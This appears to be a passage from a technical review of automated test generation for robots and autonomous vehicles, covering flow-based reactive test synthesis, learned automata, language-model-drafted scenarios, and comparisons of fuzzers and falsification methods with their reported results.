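To check visibility, the program copies the robot's own graph for each history and each position in which the robot can enter that history. This graph contains the system objective but not the test objective. In each copy, the program applies all the cuts that can be active in that history and requires a flow of at least 1 to the goal.

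Fixed obstacles do not need this check, since a route that stays open for the whole test is also visible to the robot. Instead, all copies of the same physical move must be cut together. In an example with 15 states, where the robot has to pass at least one of several marked cells, the solution has 14 cuts in the product graph but only four obstacles on the grid, and three separate routes remain.

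Badithela and colleagues had posted the first reactive version in October 2022. It posed the problem as a game in which the tester chooses the cuts and the robot looks for a bypass:

$$\min_{\text{tester}}\;\max_{\text{robot}}\;\; \frac{1}{F} + \lambda\, F_{\text{bypass}}.$$

Here $F$ is the flow through the intermediate nodes and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the bypass flow. Cuts could take fractional values, and some solutions of the game could leave a bypass open, so the program had to check for bypasses at the end. The 2024 formulation uses constraints to rule out bypasses, and on two examples it was about a thousand times faster. Its guarantees hold for every valid solution, even one the solver has not proved optimal. A tester who stops the solver early may get a test that is more restrictive than necessary, but every successful run will still pass through the test objective.

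### Why finding the cuts is hard

Finding the largest flow through a fixed network is easy. *Automated Test Synthesis via Network Flows*, an earlier chapter of the same thesis, cites a standard algorithm whose running time grows at most in proportion to $|V||E|^2$, where $|V|$ is the number of nodes and $|E|$ the number of edges. Test synthesis is harder because the same set of cuts must block some flows and preserve others. Graebener and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the product graph unless P = NP.

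The proof shows that any method for finding the cuts could also solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether the variables in a list of clauses, such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

For fixed obstacles, the construction turns each clause into a section of a graph and places the sections one after another. In each section, every variable has a node, which an entry edge connects to the section's start and an exit edge connects to the section's end. The path through these two edges is a bypass, so the tester must cut one of them. Cutting the exit edge means the variable is true, and cutting the entry edge means it is false.

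Each section also has two intermediate nodes, which provide detours. If the clause contains $a$, a detour leads from the node for $a$ around its exit edge, and the robot can take it only if the entry is open, meaning $a$ is true. If the clause contains "not $b$", a detour leads around the entry edge of $b$, and the robot can take it only if the exit is open, meaning $b$ is false. The robot can therefore cross a section exactly when its clause is true. All copies of a fixed obstacle are cut together, so a variable has the same value in every section, and the robot can get from one end of the graph to the other only if all the clauses are true at once. The proof for reactive obstacles uses the same graph, and the check for visible routes keeps the values consistent.

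NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so particular tests may still be solved quickly. The size of the product graph is a second obstacle, because long formulas can produce very large automata.

### A second robot as the obstacle

Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that doors that open and close at the right moment are hard to arrange in the real world. The 2024 version can therefore use a moving test agent, such as a second robot, to block a move by standing in the cell the first robot would enter. Fixed obstacles can close off moves into cells that the agent cannot reach. Since the agent can stand in only one cell at a time, the objective also has a small penalty for each blocked cell.

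Once the solver has chosen the cuts, a program called TuLiP looks for a strategy with which the agent can carry them out. It works with GR(1) formulas, a restricted form of temporal logic for which the time needed grows only with the cube of the number of states. The formula says that if the robot under test moves according to its graph, avoids collisions and keeps trying to reach its goal, then the agent

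- follows its own rules of movement and never moves into the robot;
- stands in the right cell whenever the robot could otherwise make a cut move;
- never blocks a move that is not cut;
- never stays in a cell from which it blocks all the robot's routes to the goal.

If no such strategy exists, the program adds a constraint that at least one cut must lie outside the rejected set, and solves the problem again. It repeats this until TuLiP finds a strategy or no valid cuts are left. The final test may leave fewer separate routes than the first plan, because the agent may be unable to carry out any of the best plans.

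In the Maze 1 example, the agent can only walk up the middle column or stand still, and the robot has to visit three places before its goal. One rejected plan required the agent to stand directly in front of the robot. While the agent stood there, the robot would see no route to the goal, and once the agent moved away, the robot could walk past without visiting the first of the three places. After four rejected plans, the program found one that works. The agent starts in the bottom row and moves up as the robot visits each place, then walks off the grid so that it does not block the robot unnecessarily.

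### Tests with quadrupeds

The Caltech group tried the method on the Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot. In the "beaver rescue" experiment, the robot has to fetch a beaver from a corridor and bring it back to the laboratory. Two doors connect the corridor and the laboratory, and the test objective is that the robot uses both. The robot left through door 2, and the test shut that door while the robot was collecting the beaver, so it had to come back through door 1. If the robot had left through door 1, the test would have shut door 1 instead.

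A second experiment tested whether the robot would jump, lie down and stand on its way to the corridor. Each of three doors had lights at different heights that showed which movement might unlock it. The robot first stood at the middle door, and the light turned red. It then jumped and stood at the first door, again without success. At the third door it lay down, the last of the three movements, and the light turned green.

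In the Mars exploration example, the robot has to drop off any rock or ice samples it picks up and must not run out of fuel. Obstacles forced it to pass both kinds of sample and to reach a point where it had too little fuel to get to the goal. It refuelled twice, dropped off the samples and reached the goal. The set of obstacles in this run was valid but suboptimal, because it left one separate route and the best set leaves two.

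In Maze 2, a second quadruped acted as the test agent, and the robot under test had to visit two places before its goal. The robot visited the upper place, then found the agent blocking its way. It tried the centre, where the agent blocked it again, and then went round through the lower place. In a simulation with a different controller, the robot visited the lower place first, and the agent, using the same strategy, made it go to the upper one.

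*Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis* gives these figures for the 2024 formulation:

| Example | What blocks the robot | Whole-number variables | Time to choose the cuts | Time to find the agent's strategy | Separate routes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver rescue | doors | 8 | 0.0001 s | – | 2 |
| Jump, lie, stand | doors | 106 | 0.0005 s | – | 3 |
| Refuelling | fixed obstacles | 1,014 | 0.9 s | – | 2 |
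| Mars exploration | fixed obstacles | 13,178 | 47 s | – | 2 |
| Maze 1 | agent | 355 | 0.001 s | 100 s | 1 |
| Maze 2 | agent | 176 | 0.03 s | 7 s | 2 |

These experiments are good evidence that the method can steer a robot, including a physical one, but much weaker evidence that it finds faults. The chapter describes no run in which the robot failed, and in the 2023 experiments TuLiP also computed the robot's own high-level controller from a formula. Such a controller replans properly when a door closes, which the method assumes the robot will do. The group did not try a learned controller, which might not replan properly.

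### How the solving time grows

The 2021 static method quickly became impractical because its running time grew exponentially with the size of the grid. The group tested the 2024 version on 20 random grids for each size and type of objective. The Gurobi solver had ten minutes to find any valid set of cuts and one more minute to prove that it was the best. Many of the reported times are close to 60 seconds because the solver used up that extra minute.

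The number of basic statements in the formulas matters as much as the size of the grid. The table shows how often the solver found valid cuts for reactive obstacles when the objectives included reactions:

| Basic statements | States in the product of the two automata | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 | 15 × 15 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
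| 7 | 68 | 100% | 90% | 15% | 0% |

Building the product graph alone took more than 14 minutes with seven statements on the largest grid, although the group had written that part in simple, unoptimised Python. A 20 × 20 grid is small for a real building, so a tester would have to model rooms and doors instead of individual floor tiles. The group has since released the method as Floras, an open-source Python package.

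### Aiming at a fault, or playing against the clock

Other reactive tests start from a suspected fault instead of a situation. In *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications*, Bloem, Fey and colleagues (2018) compute a test strategy from the system's requirements and a hypothesized fault. If the system has that fault, the strategy is guaranteed to expose it. When they tested a safety-critical component of a real satellite, the strategies could detect bugs that random testing had difficulty finding. This is more direct evidence of fault detection than the quadruped experiments provide. However, the tester has to describe the fault in terms of the system's outputs, which Graebener and colleagues consider impractical for complex faults that involve many outputs at once.

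The Caltech method also has no clock, so it can require a robot to pass one place before another, but not to arrive within five seconds. *Learning in Uppaal for Test Case Generation for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gu, 2023) proposes a method that includes time, using timed game automata, which have clocks and divide the actions between two players. Engineers normally compute a strategy for the system and treat the environment as its opponent. Gu reverses the roles and computes strategies for the environment.

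In a small example, a system should return to its initial location within two steps. After the first step, the environment can either send it back or send it to another location, from which it needs a third step. A hostile environment learns to choose the longer route. Uppaal, a verification program, trains the environment by simulating many runs and learning from those in which the environment wins. Different rewards produce friendly, neutral or hostile environments. Statistical model checking then estimates which of the resulting tests are most likely to reveal a bug.

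Gu's paper is a short proposal without experimental results, so it is not yet known how well this works. It also has no equivalent of the Caltech group's visibility constraint. An environment trained only to defeat the system under test may create situations in which no system could succeed, and a failure there is little evidence about the system's quality. The tester would also need to check that a good controller could have passed, as Zeng and colleagues do for their traffic scenarios.

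### Where the guarantee stops

The Caltech guarantee is that any robot that reaches its goal has passed through the test objective. A robot that stops at the first closed door and stays there has failed a test it could have passed, but the tester still does not know how it would have handled the low battery. This could happen often with an overcautious controller like TCP in the VIVAS experiments. The tester also has to find out why a robot failed. Graebener proposes a "diagnostics map" for this, which traces a violated guarantee of the whole system back to possible causes in its parts.

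The guarantee also depends on the graph of the robot's moves. The method does not need the controller's code, but it needs a complete list of states and the moves between them, and the lower levels of the robot's software must carry out those moves as the graph describes. If the robot can squeeze past an obstacle that the graph treats as blocking a passage, it has a bypass that the optimisation did not account for. If it slips or turns too wide and ends up in a position outside the graph, the test strategy does not specify what to do next.

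The robot must also notice every closed passage before it commits to a move. A robot with a poor camera might walk into the test agent, but that would be a fault in perception, and the test was designed to find faults in decision-making. The program checks for a visible route in each history separately, using only that history's closures. A robot that still has a reopened door marked as closed on its map, and then finds another door closed, could therefore conclude that no route is left.

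The computed test fixes the order of events but not exact positions, speeds or friction. Graebener and colleagues suggest leaving these values to falsification programs, which search for the combination most likely to make the robot fail. The thesis chapter lists this as future work, along with timing constraints and a way to choose test objectives that together cover more of what the robot might meet.

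## Where does the graph or automaton come from, and who checks it?

Every generator described so far starts from a model, and errors in the model carry over into the tests, as the inaccurate accelerations in the VIVAS model did. An expert can write the model by hand, or a program can learn it from recorded behaviour. A language model can also draft scenarios from a written description without using a graph.

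### Writing the model by hand

Modelling effort depends partly on the notation. *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) compared two notations for testing robots that work with people. Timed automata, which Uppaal can explore, are finite automata with clocks. Belief-desire-intention agents are small programs with a store of facts ("beliefs"), a list of goals ("desires") and a library of prepared plans. At each point, an interpreter picks a plan whose conditions match the current facts, and this plan becomes the agent's "intention".

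Araiza-Illan and colleagues got tests from the automata by writing a formula for each situation they wanted, such as the robot reaching a certain place within a minute. Uppaal then returned a run in which that situation occurred. To get tests from the agents, they chose a set of beliefs, such as how many objects the person would ask for and whether the person would get bored, and let the agents run. In both cases they removed the robot's own actions from the run and used the rest as the abstract test.

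In the first case study, a robot hands a person four table legs, one at a time. It should release a leg only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the leg, holding it and has a hand near it. In the second, a robot brings food, clears the table and checks the fridge and the taps in a flat where a small dog lives. Each robot ran about 265 lines of Python in a simulator. Every method supplied 160 tests for the table legs and 50 for the flat, and random action sequences served as a baseline.

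| | Timed automata | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Table legs: time to write the model | about 10.5 hours | about 6 hours |
| Table legs: lines of model code | 725 | 348 |
| Table legs: time to generate a test | 0.001 to 33 s | 5 s |
| Flat: time to write the model | about 5.5 hours | about 3 hours |
| Flat: lines of model code | 722 | 131 |
| Flat: time to generate a test | 0.001 to 2.8 s | 1 s |

The agents took a little over half as long to write as the automata, which also needed 114 hand-written formulas that require a good knowledge of logic. Both notations suited both tasks, but each task needed a new model, and the parts reused were mainly the monitors that checked the requirements. The two tasks were small and the hours were estimates, so the ratio could be quite different for a larger system.

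Tests generated from the automata and the agents did better than random sequences at reaching rare situations. Araiza-Illan and colleagues sorted the possible exchanges over the table legs into 14 groups. Both sets of model-based tests reached all 14, while the random tests missed three, all of which required the person to ask for three or four legs. But the random tests were far better at catching the robot closing its hand when the person was too close, which they did 31 times, compared with twice for the automata and four times for the agents.

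Araiza-Illan and colleagues conclude that the agents were the most effective at finding violations, because the robot released a leg when the person was not ready in two agent tests and in no others. If two violations had fallen at random among the 162 runs from either model that checked this rule, both would have been in agent tests about 16 percent of the time. The automata produced more violating tests for six of the ten requirements, and the agents for two. These counts don't show which model is more effective either, because one collision with the dog knocks the robot over and can break several requirements at once. A better argument for the agents is that they were quicker to write.

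### Learning an automaton from behaviour

Plambeck (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Models for Discrete and Hybrid Systems*, a thesis from Hamburg University of Technology, describes two standard ways to learn an automaton. The simpler one, state merging, works from a fixed set of recordings. For the corridor and the door, a program would proceed as follows:

1. It arranges the recorded sequences in a tree, where sequences share a branch for as long as they agree.
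2. It picks two states of the tree, such as those after "clear" and after "person", and merges them provisionally.
3. It keeps the merger unless the automaton now accepts a sequence that is known to be impossible.
4. It repeats this until no permitted merger is left.

The states after "clear" and "person" correctly become the single state $q_1$. But the program may also merge the states for different waiting times, which creates a loop that lets the door stay closed forever. Only a sequence marked as impossible would prevent this, such as a wait of four steps before the door opens, but recordings contain only sequences that happened. The problem is smaller for Mealy machines, automata whose transitions each have an input and an output. Two states of a Mealy machine cannot merge if the same input produces different outputs, so the program needs no sequences marked as impossible.

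Query-based learning requires access to the system. The learning program runs chosen input sequences on the system, builds a provisional automaton from the results, and compares the automaton with the system on further sequences. If they differ, the program runs more queries and corrects the automaton. A complete comparison is rarely possible when the system's inner workings are unknown, so the program usually tries a limited number of random sequences and stops if it finds no difference.

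Plambeck tried both approaches on a simulated robot vacuum cleaner that drives until it touches an obstacle, backs up, turns and drives on. State merging recovered this cycle from two recordings of five metres each. But the learned automaton allowed the robot to stop only after driving forward, because both recordings ended that way. Query-based learning recovered the full behaviour.

The queries can take a long time. In another experiment the program steered the vacuum cleaner back and forth along a line. With moves of one metre, it needed 213 queries and 75 seconds to learn an automaton with four states. With moves of 25 centimetres, it needed 648 queries and 227 seconds to learn one with ten states. If each query took a minute on a physical robot, learning the ten-state automaton would take almost 11 hours.

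In *Automata Learning for Automated Test Generation of Real Time Localization Systems*, Plambeck, Schyga and colleagues (2021) learned an automaton from recordings of a physical system and generated tests from it. They pushed a trolley with a laser-based positioning system around a test area of 80 square metres while cameras recorded its true position. They reduced each measurement to the direction the trolley faced (north, east, south or west) and whether the position error was critical, which in the thesis means more than 15 centimetres. Merging repeated measurements cut a recording of about 10,000 data points to fewer than 100 observations.

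The program learned a Mealy machine with three states, and six short sequences of directions covered all its transitions. To turn a sequence into a test, the tester moves the trolley one metre for each direction in the sequence, so "south, east" means one metre south and then one metre east.

In a further experiment, the group learned models from five recordings and checked them against three others. The model with four directions fitted all three, the model with six fitted two, and the model with eight fitted only one. The finer models would have needed more recordings to be reliable. They also required more tests, with 54 for eight directions and 25 for four. The study reports the number of tests but no faults found by them.

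When recordings are scarce, one can learn many automata from random subsets and let them vote on each output. In Plambeck's experiments with five simulated machines, the vote predicted the outputs better than a single learned automaton. But voting does not produce a single explicit graph from which a generator could take paths.

A model learned from the system under test includes its faults as normal behaviour. If a delivery robot always brakes late, the automaton learned from it will permit late braking. Such a model can help testers choose which situations to test, but they need a separate oracle to judge whether the robot behaved correctly.

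Turning measurements into a few symbols also discards the physics. A boiler, for example, switches its heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and between switches the temperature follows a differential equation. A hybrid automaton describes both the switching and the temperature change, using a state for each mode, an equation within each state, and conditions for switching.

Plambeck developed two algorithms that learn hybrid models from recordings. They cut the recordings where the behaviour changes, group the segments that follow the same dynamics, describe each group mathematically and build a model from the results. Plambeck concludes that the algorithms make learning hybrid systems efficient and that engineers can still read the models. A hybrid model could in principle supply the laws of motion that engineers otherwise have to add to a scenario by hand. However, symbolic regression,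 one of the techniques involved, searches for a formula that fits the data and may miss the true formula even when the data are complete and noise-free.

### Drafting scenarios with a language model

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, start from the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. They describe the environment, the system and its requirements in text and give the description to a language model that runs on a laptop. The model drafts four scenarios at a time, because larger batches led to formatting errors. A different language model criticises each draft, and the first model then revises it. After the simulation, a short program checks the results. If the robot did badly, the next prompt is for similar scenarios, and otherwise it is for new ones.

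Hodge and colleagues tested a learned controller for a simulated robot that has to visit up to 20 numbered tiles in a round room, in order and without hitting obstacles. They compared 512 drafted scenarios with 512 from each of two random generators, running every scenario 50 times. The robot completed 82.0 and 79.6 percent of the runs in the two random sets. In the drafted set, it completed fewer runs and had more collisions. One drafted scenario, with a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, led to 144 collisions in 50 runs.

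This comparison is weak evidence that the language model found especially difficult arrangements. Its drafts generally had ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximum for both, while the random generators used the whole range. A fairer baseline would place ten obstacles and 20 tiles at random. The drafts also covered less of the room than the random scenarios. Some drafts exceeded the prompt's limit of ten obstacles, although the second language model was supposed to catch such errors. Hodge and colleagues recommend using ordinary program code for this kind of check.

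They also use the language model's descriptions of its scenarios to work out what caused the failures. An engineer should check those descriptions against the coordinates, since one revised scenario's description mentions both a dense cluster near the start and a clear path out of it.

Mughees, Sudheerbabu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models for Black-Box Testing of FMU-Based Simulations*, measured how often drafts are wrong. They gave GPT-4.1 the documentation for a simulated oil-cooling system for ship engines. The model first wrote goals in words, for example that the oil temperature should settle again after a sudden increase in engine load. It then turned each goal into one or more plans with numbers. In one plan, the load rises from 0.5 to 0.9 after 150 seconds, and the oil must be within one degree of its target by 700 seconds and stay there.

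Without expert review, six rounds produced 54 scenarios, of which 25 were valid. The valid share varied from 30 to 78 percent and averaged 47 percent. Some goals did not capture how the system was supposed to behave, and others had unrealistic pass conditions. When an expert edited or discarded faulty goals and plans, nearly all the scenarios were valid, as expected, since this step removes invalid ones. Generating a batch took less than a minute, so the expert's review probably takes most of the time, but the study does not report how long it took. The study used GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, and the best models of late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes.

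Mughees and colleagues also imitated 70 faults by altering the recorded outputs after the simulation, without changing the cooling system itself. The expert's scenarios detected 48 of them, and six reviewed scenarios from the language model detected 47. This shows that the two sets of scenarios had about equally strict pass conditions, but it is poor evidence that their inputs would trigger a real fault.

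Language models are more reliable when they only have to fill in a form. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) had GPT-4o mini read crash reports and enter the weather, road, vehicles and traffic rules into fixed fields. A template then turned the fields into a program in Scenic, the scene language that STADA also uses, so the language model never wrote simulator code. On 50 reports, the entries agreed with a hand-written reference 99 percent of the time, with the lowest agreement, 97 percent, for the vehicles and their behaviour.

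Crash reports are often incomplete, so the program fills the gaps with fixed values. A vehicle of unknown speed drives at 10 metres per second, and one of unknown direction comes from the front. These values keep every scenario runnable, but a tester could easily mistake them for facts about the crash.

### Replaying recordings against the model

A model can permit things that never happen or omit things that do. One way to find omissions is to check the model against recordings. CEA-List, a French research institute, describes how it does this for driverless cars in *Automated generation of test scenarios for autonomous vehicle safety*. Engineers simulate the vehicle and record measurements such as its acceleration over time. They translate the measurements into the model's vocabulary, for example "steady acceleration", and check whether the model permits the resulting sequence. If it does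 not, they refine the model and repeat the check. CEA-List tried the method on a cut-in. *Symbolic Model-based Design and Generation of Logical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles Validation*, from the same project, used the same kind of comparison to look for gaps in a model of a real autopilot module.

In the hospital corridor, a recording might show a person who walks past the robot, then returns to its side while it waits at the door. The automaton has no event for this and permits only "open" and "closed" from $q_1$, so the replay ends in the sink and the engineer learns that something is missing from the automaton.

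To repair the model, the engineer adds two events, "open, person back" and "closed, person back". Both are possible only after "person", so $q_1$ can no longer serve all three corridor conditions. If the person turns back at most once and stays for one step, the model changes as follows:

| | Original model | Model with a person who may turn back |
|---|---|---|
| States, without the sink | 6 | 10 |
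| Scenarios | 12 | 22 |
| Scenarios that expose a robot that ignores people at the door | 0 | 3 |

The robot in the last row detects people in the corridor but not while it waits at the door. It passes all twelve original scenarios, however often the tester runs them. In three of the ten new scenarios, the person is back at the last step before the door opens. The robot should be stopped at the next step, but it detects the open door and drives off.

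Replaying finds only omissions that show up in the recordings. If the simulated people never turn back, more simulated recordings won't show that real people do. CEA-List's scenario database therefore also draws on real accidents and road tests. Even if nobody turns back in 300 independent, typical recorded trips, people could still turn back on about 1 percent of trips, by the rule of thumb for clean runs. In a hospital with 500 trips a day, that is five times a day.

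Replaying recordings cannot reveal that a model is too permissive. An automaton with a single state that accepts any event would accept every recording, but it would generate nonsensical scenarios. To find this kind of error, the tester has to generate scenarios from the model and check whether the simulator can carry them out, as Goyal and colleagues did with VIVAS.

### What an expert has to judge

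A recording may deviate from the model because the program that translates measurements into events mistook a trolley for a person, or because the simulator moved somebody through a wall. If an engineer adds every deviation to the model, the tests will eventually include such errors, so somebody has to decide which deviations are real.

Experts also review models before any recordings exist. Araiza-Illan and colleagues stepped through their automata and agents by hand and included this in the modelling time. In the study by Mughees and colleagues, the expert reviewed the goals before the language model turned them into plans, because a faulty goal would have led to faulty plans and scenarios.

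Reviewers are better at spotting a wrong scenario than a missing one. An expert who reads the twelve corridor scenarios will find each realistic, but none would remind the expert that a person might turn back. The engineer who forgot this event is unlikely to notice its absence, but a nurse or porter who uses the corridor every day has a better chance.

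## How does scenario generation differ from fuzzing in aims and cost?

A generator cannot produce an event that its model leaves out, such as the person who turns back in the hospital corridor. Fuzzing needs no such model. A fuzzer starts from a few scenarios, changes them at random, runs them, and keeps changing the ones that brought the controller closest to failure. It can reach situations that nobody thought to list, but only if its changes can produce them, so a fuzzer that alters only starting positions and speeds will never make a person turn back either.

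### The fuzzing loop

Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, built an early fuzzer for learned controllers that make one decision after another. It treats the controller as a black box and needs only the states of the simulation and the reward, a running score that falls when, for example, a car runs a red light or collides. In the driving simulator CARLA, its input is the starting position and angle of 100 vehicles. The loop works as follows:

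1. For two hours, the fuzzer runs random starting scenarios and stores them as seeds. It also runs a slightly changed copy of each seed. If the reward changes from $r$ to $r_\Delta$ after a change of size $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, the seed's "energy" is $|r - r_\Delta| / \lVert\Delta\rVert$, which is high where the controller is sensitive to small changes.
2. It picks a seed with probability proportional to its energy.
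3. It mutates the seed by adding small random noise, and discards the result if the simulator rejects it as invalid.
4. It runs the controller from the new starting state.
5. If the controller crashes, the fuzzer records a failure. Otherwise it keeps the new scenario as a seed if the reward was lower than for the parent, or if the run passed through unfamiliar states. Then it returns to step 2, until 12 hours are up.

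To check whether a new run reaches unfamiliar states, MDPFuzz fits a probability distribution to the earlier runs and computes how likely the new one is under it. This takes a quarter of a second however many runs came before. Comparing a new run with 1,000 stored ones took 54 seconds, which could easily have slowed down the fuzzing loop.

MDPFuzz changes only the start of a run, because moving vehicles mid-run would produce impossible sequences. Pang and colleagues also found that a brief wrong decision rarely causes a failure. They forced a simulated car to steer hard left or right in randomly chosen frames. None of 1,000 runs crashed when 1 percent of frames were altered, and 11.5 percent crashed when half the frames were.

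In 12 hours, MDPFuzz found between 81 and 162 crashes on average for each of five controllers. It tried about 3,200 to 3,500 mutated scenarios in CARLA and 531,000 in a simple navigation game, so the time per simulation largely determines how many scenarios such a search can try.

### Falsification

Falsification replaces the reward with a score computed from a formal requirement. The score, called robustness, is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it, and its size shows by how much. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, define it for each part of a formula. For a basic statement such as "the gap is greater than 0", it is the distance from the boundary between true and false. The operators then combine these numbers:

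$$\rho(\neg\varphi) = -\rho(\varphi), \qquad \rho(\varphi \lor \psi) = \max(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi)), \qquad \rho(G\,\varphi) = \min_t \rho(\varphi, t).$$

In one example, a car follows another, and the gap between them must stay greater than 0 from time 5 onwards. One run violates this requirement with a robustness of −1.0841, and the worst violation occurs at about time 5.24. A falsification program looks for such runs by minimising robustness over all the inputs it may choose.

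The score can also guide a search towards a precondition. Suppose that for the corridor robot "near" means within 2 metres and "stopped" means slower than 0.05 metres per second. "If a person is near, the robot is stopped at the next step" is equivalent to "no person is near, or the robot is stopped at the next step", so its robustness is the larger of two numbers:

| Distance to person | Robot's speed at next step | Distance − 2 | 0.05 − speed | Robustness |
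|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.8 m/s | 3 | −0.75 | 3 |
| 2.5 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 m | 0.8 m/s | −1 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

Each step towards the person lowers the score, so the search finds the relevant situation without a model of the corridor. The calculation compares metres with metres per second, so the choice of units affects the search. The search can be guided this way only by quantities that vary smoothly. In an empty corridor, there is no distance to a person to reduce. If the door is closed, the robot stands still and the robustness never falls below 0.05, however close the person comes. The search has to find the combination of a person and an open door by chance, whereas the automaton lists it.

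A search that finds no failure does not prove that the untested inputs are safe. Tuncali and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide in general whether the robustness of such a system stays positive in every run. They also warn that a search whose only requirement is "never collide" may produce crashes that no driver could avoid, because the program can make other vehicles ram the car under test.

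### What it means when nothing fails

Researchers usually judge a fuzzer by the failures it finds in a fixed time, and a model-based generator by the share of specified situations it produces. The STADA results concern only coverage, while Pang and colleagues reported crashes but had no list of situations to cover, so neither set of results can show which approach is better.

The difference matters most when a controller passes every test. If a fuzzing campaign finds no failures, the tester knows that this particular search found none in the time it had. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that MDPFuzz cannot find all the inputs that cause crashes. The statistical bounds for random sampling do not apply, because a fuzzer chooses each scenario based on earlier results instead of drawing it independently. A strong fuzzer that finds nothing is still some evidence in the controller's favour, especially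 if the same fuzzer quickly found failures in similar controllers, but that evidence is hard to quantify.

If a model-based campaign finds no failures, the tester can list the situations that occurred and state that the controller handled each at least once. This claim is more definite than fuzzing supports, but it is narrow, because the controller may still fail in the same situation when a person is half a metre closer, a variation that a fuzzer would probably try.

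### Five fuzzers against random testing

The most detailed comparison of fuzzers for learned controllers is *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, July 2026). It compares five fuzzers and random testing on three controllers trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a reward. Each method ran five times on each task, for 12 hours each time.

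In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb out of a valley within 200 steps. The fuzzers could change only its starting position. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot must walk over rough ground for 300 steps without falling, and 15 numbers describe the starting conditions. In CARLA, a car must reach its destination without a collision, and the fuzzers could change 63 numbers, including the weather, the route and the positions of other vehicles. All three controllers were fairly reliable, failing in 1.1, 1.6 and 7.2 percent of 1,000 random scenarios. (For simplicity, the study calls every failure a crash, even when a car merely fails to arrive.)

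Kang and colleagues counted a crash as valid only if a second, stronger controller completed the same scenario. This removes impossible scenarios, but also difficult ones that defeat both controllers. The table gives the average number of valid crashes. The last column gives the average number of groups a clustering program formed when it sorted the CARLA crashes by how the car behaved.

| Method | What guides it | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA | Kinds of crash in CARLA |
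|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | nothing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz, revised version | sensitivity to small changes | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | search for failures that differ in behaviour | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | a generative model of normal scenarios | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | novelty of the states | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
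| SeqDivFuzz | early stop for runs that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |

Random testing found the second-most crashes on both of the simpler tasks. On MountainCar it found only 2 percent fewer than MDPFuzz, a gap no larger than the variation between repetitions. Random testing spends no time on analysis, so it can run more tests. On BipedalWalker it ran about 445,000, compared with 132,000 for QDFuzz and 7,413 for SeqDivFuzz. Only 1.8 percent of the random tests failed, compared with 5.6 percent for QDFuzz, but random testing still found more crashes than QDFuzz.

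In CARLA, simulation takes up most of the time, so every method ran roughly 1,900 to 2,400 tests and good guidance helped more. MDPFuzz and QDFuzz found the most crashes on average, but their results varied widely between repetitions, with standard deviations of 55 and 68 percent of the mean. Five repetitions are too few to rank those two with confidence. Random testing found about the same number of crashes in each repetition.

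The share of tests a controller fails depends on how the tests are generated as well as on the controller. In CARLA, the same car failed 6.6 percent of the random tests and 15.2 percent of those from MDPFuzz.

In CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes, but they were the least varied. Its 291 crashes fell into two groups, while the 157 from random testing fell into about six. Varied starting conditions did not guarantee varied failures either. On BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz's crashes came from eight groups of starting conditions but showed only two kinds of behaviour, whereas QDFuzz's came from two groups and showed about 16.

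On all three tasks, the methods found crashes from almost entirely different starting seeds. Two searches that had each found most of the failures would overlap heavily, so a single 12-hour campaign probably misses most of them. But the overlap was measured by seed, and two fuzzers can reach essentially the same crash from different seeds. Kang and colleagues recommend combining fuzzers, such as MDPFuzz for quantity and QDFuzz for variety.

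They also retrained the BipedalWalker controller on the crashes from each method and fuzzed it again. Only SeqDivFuzz's crashes, the smallest set, produced a controller in which all six methods found fewer crashes than before, by 2 to 80 percent. After retraining on CureFuzz's crashes, random testing found 48 percent more crashes than before. A fuzzer's crash count alone is therefore not enough to judge how useful it is for repairing a controller.

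### Why CureFuzz did well in one study and badly in another

CureFuzz had looked much stronger when He, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*. It measures novelty with two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to predict the first one's output for the states that the controller passes through. The prediction is good for familiar states and poor for new ones, so the average error over a run, $i$, is a measure of its novelty. A seed's energy is

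$$E = e^{-\alpha r} + e^{\beta i} + \gamma r',$$

where $r$ is the reward, $r'$ is how far the final state moves after a small change to the start, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. Seeds with low rewards, novel states or unstable outcomes therefore get more attention.

He and colleagues compared CureFuzz with the original MDPFuzz and with G-Model, which they describe as model-based. Their average crash counts after 12 hours were:

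| Controller | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 |
| CARLA, imitation of an expert | 86 | 113 | 181 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 183 | 138 | 268 |
| Cooperative navigation game | 52 | 185 | 85 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 281 | 658 |

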